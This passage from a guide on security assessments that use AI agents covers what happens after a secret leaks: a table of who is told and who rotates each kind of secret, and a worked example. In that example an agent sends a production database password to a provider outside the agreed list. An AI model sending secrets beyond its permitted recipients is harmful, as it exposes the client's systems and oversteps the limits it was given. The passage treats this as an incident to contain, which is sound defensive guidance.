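8. What happens after a mistake: whom the tester tells, how soon, and who replaces the secret.

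The last point takes the most preparation, because the person who notices a leak usually can't fix it. A tester who has sent a production password to the wrong company has no authority to change it, and changing it would probably break the application.

| Secret that went astray | Whom the tester tells | Who rotates it |
|---|---|---|
| Test login the client created for the assessment | The client's contact for the test | The client, who can simply disable it |
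| Production password | The client's security team, at once | The team that runs the system, after checking which programs use it |
| Supplier's key found in the client's files | The client, who tells the supplier | The supplier or the company that issued the key |
| Another user's access token | The client's security team and privacy officer | The team that runs the application, by ending the user's session |
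| The testing firm's own key for the model | The firm's security lead, and the client if the key could reach its data | The testing firm |

Suppose a consultant notices that an agent sent the production database password to a provider outside the agreed list. The consultant stops the agent and phones the client's security team, giving the file and line where the password is stored but not the password itself, since a message quoting it would create another copy. The client replaces the password, keeps the new one out of that file, and checks the database's login records from the time of the first request. The testing firm asks the provider to delete what it holds, but the client shouldn't wait for a reply before changing the password. The firm also saves its own record of the agent's request with the password masked.

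For this to work at 11 p.m., the contract needs to list a phone number that somebody answers at night and name a deputy who also has permission to change production passwords.
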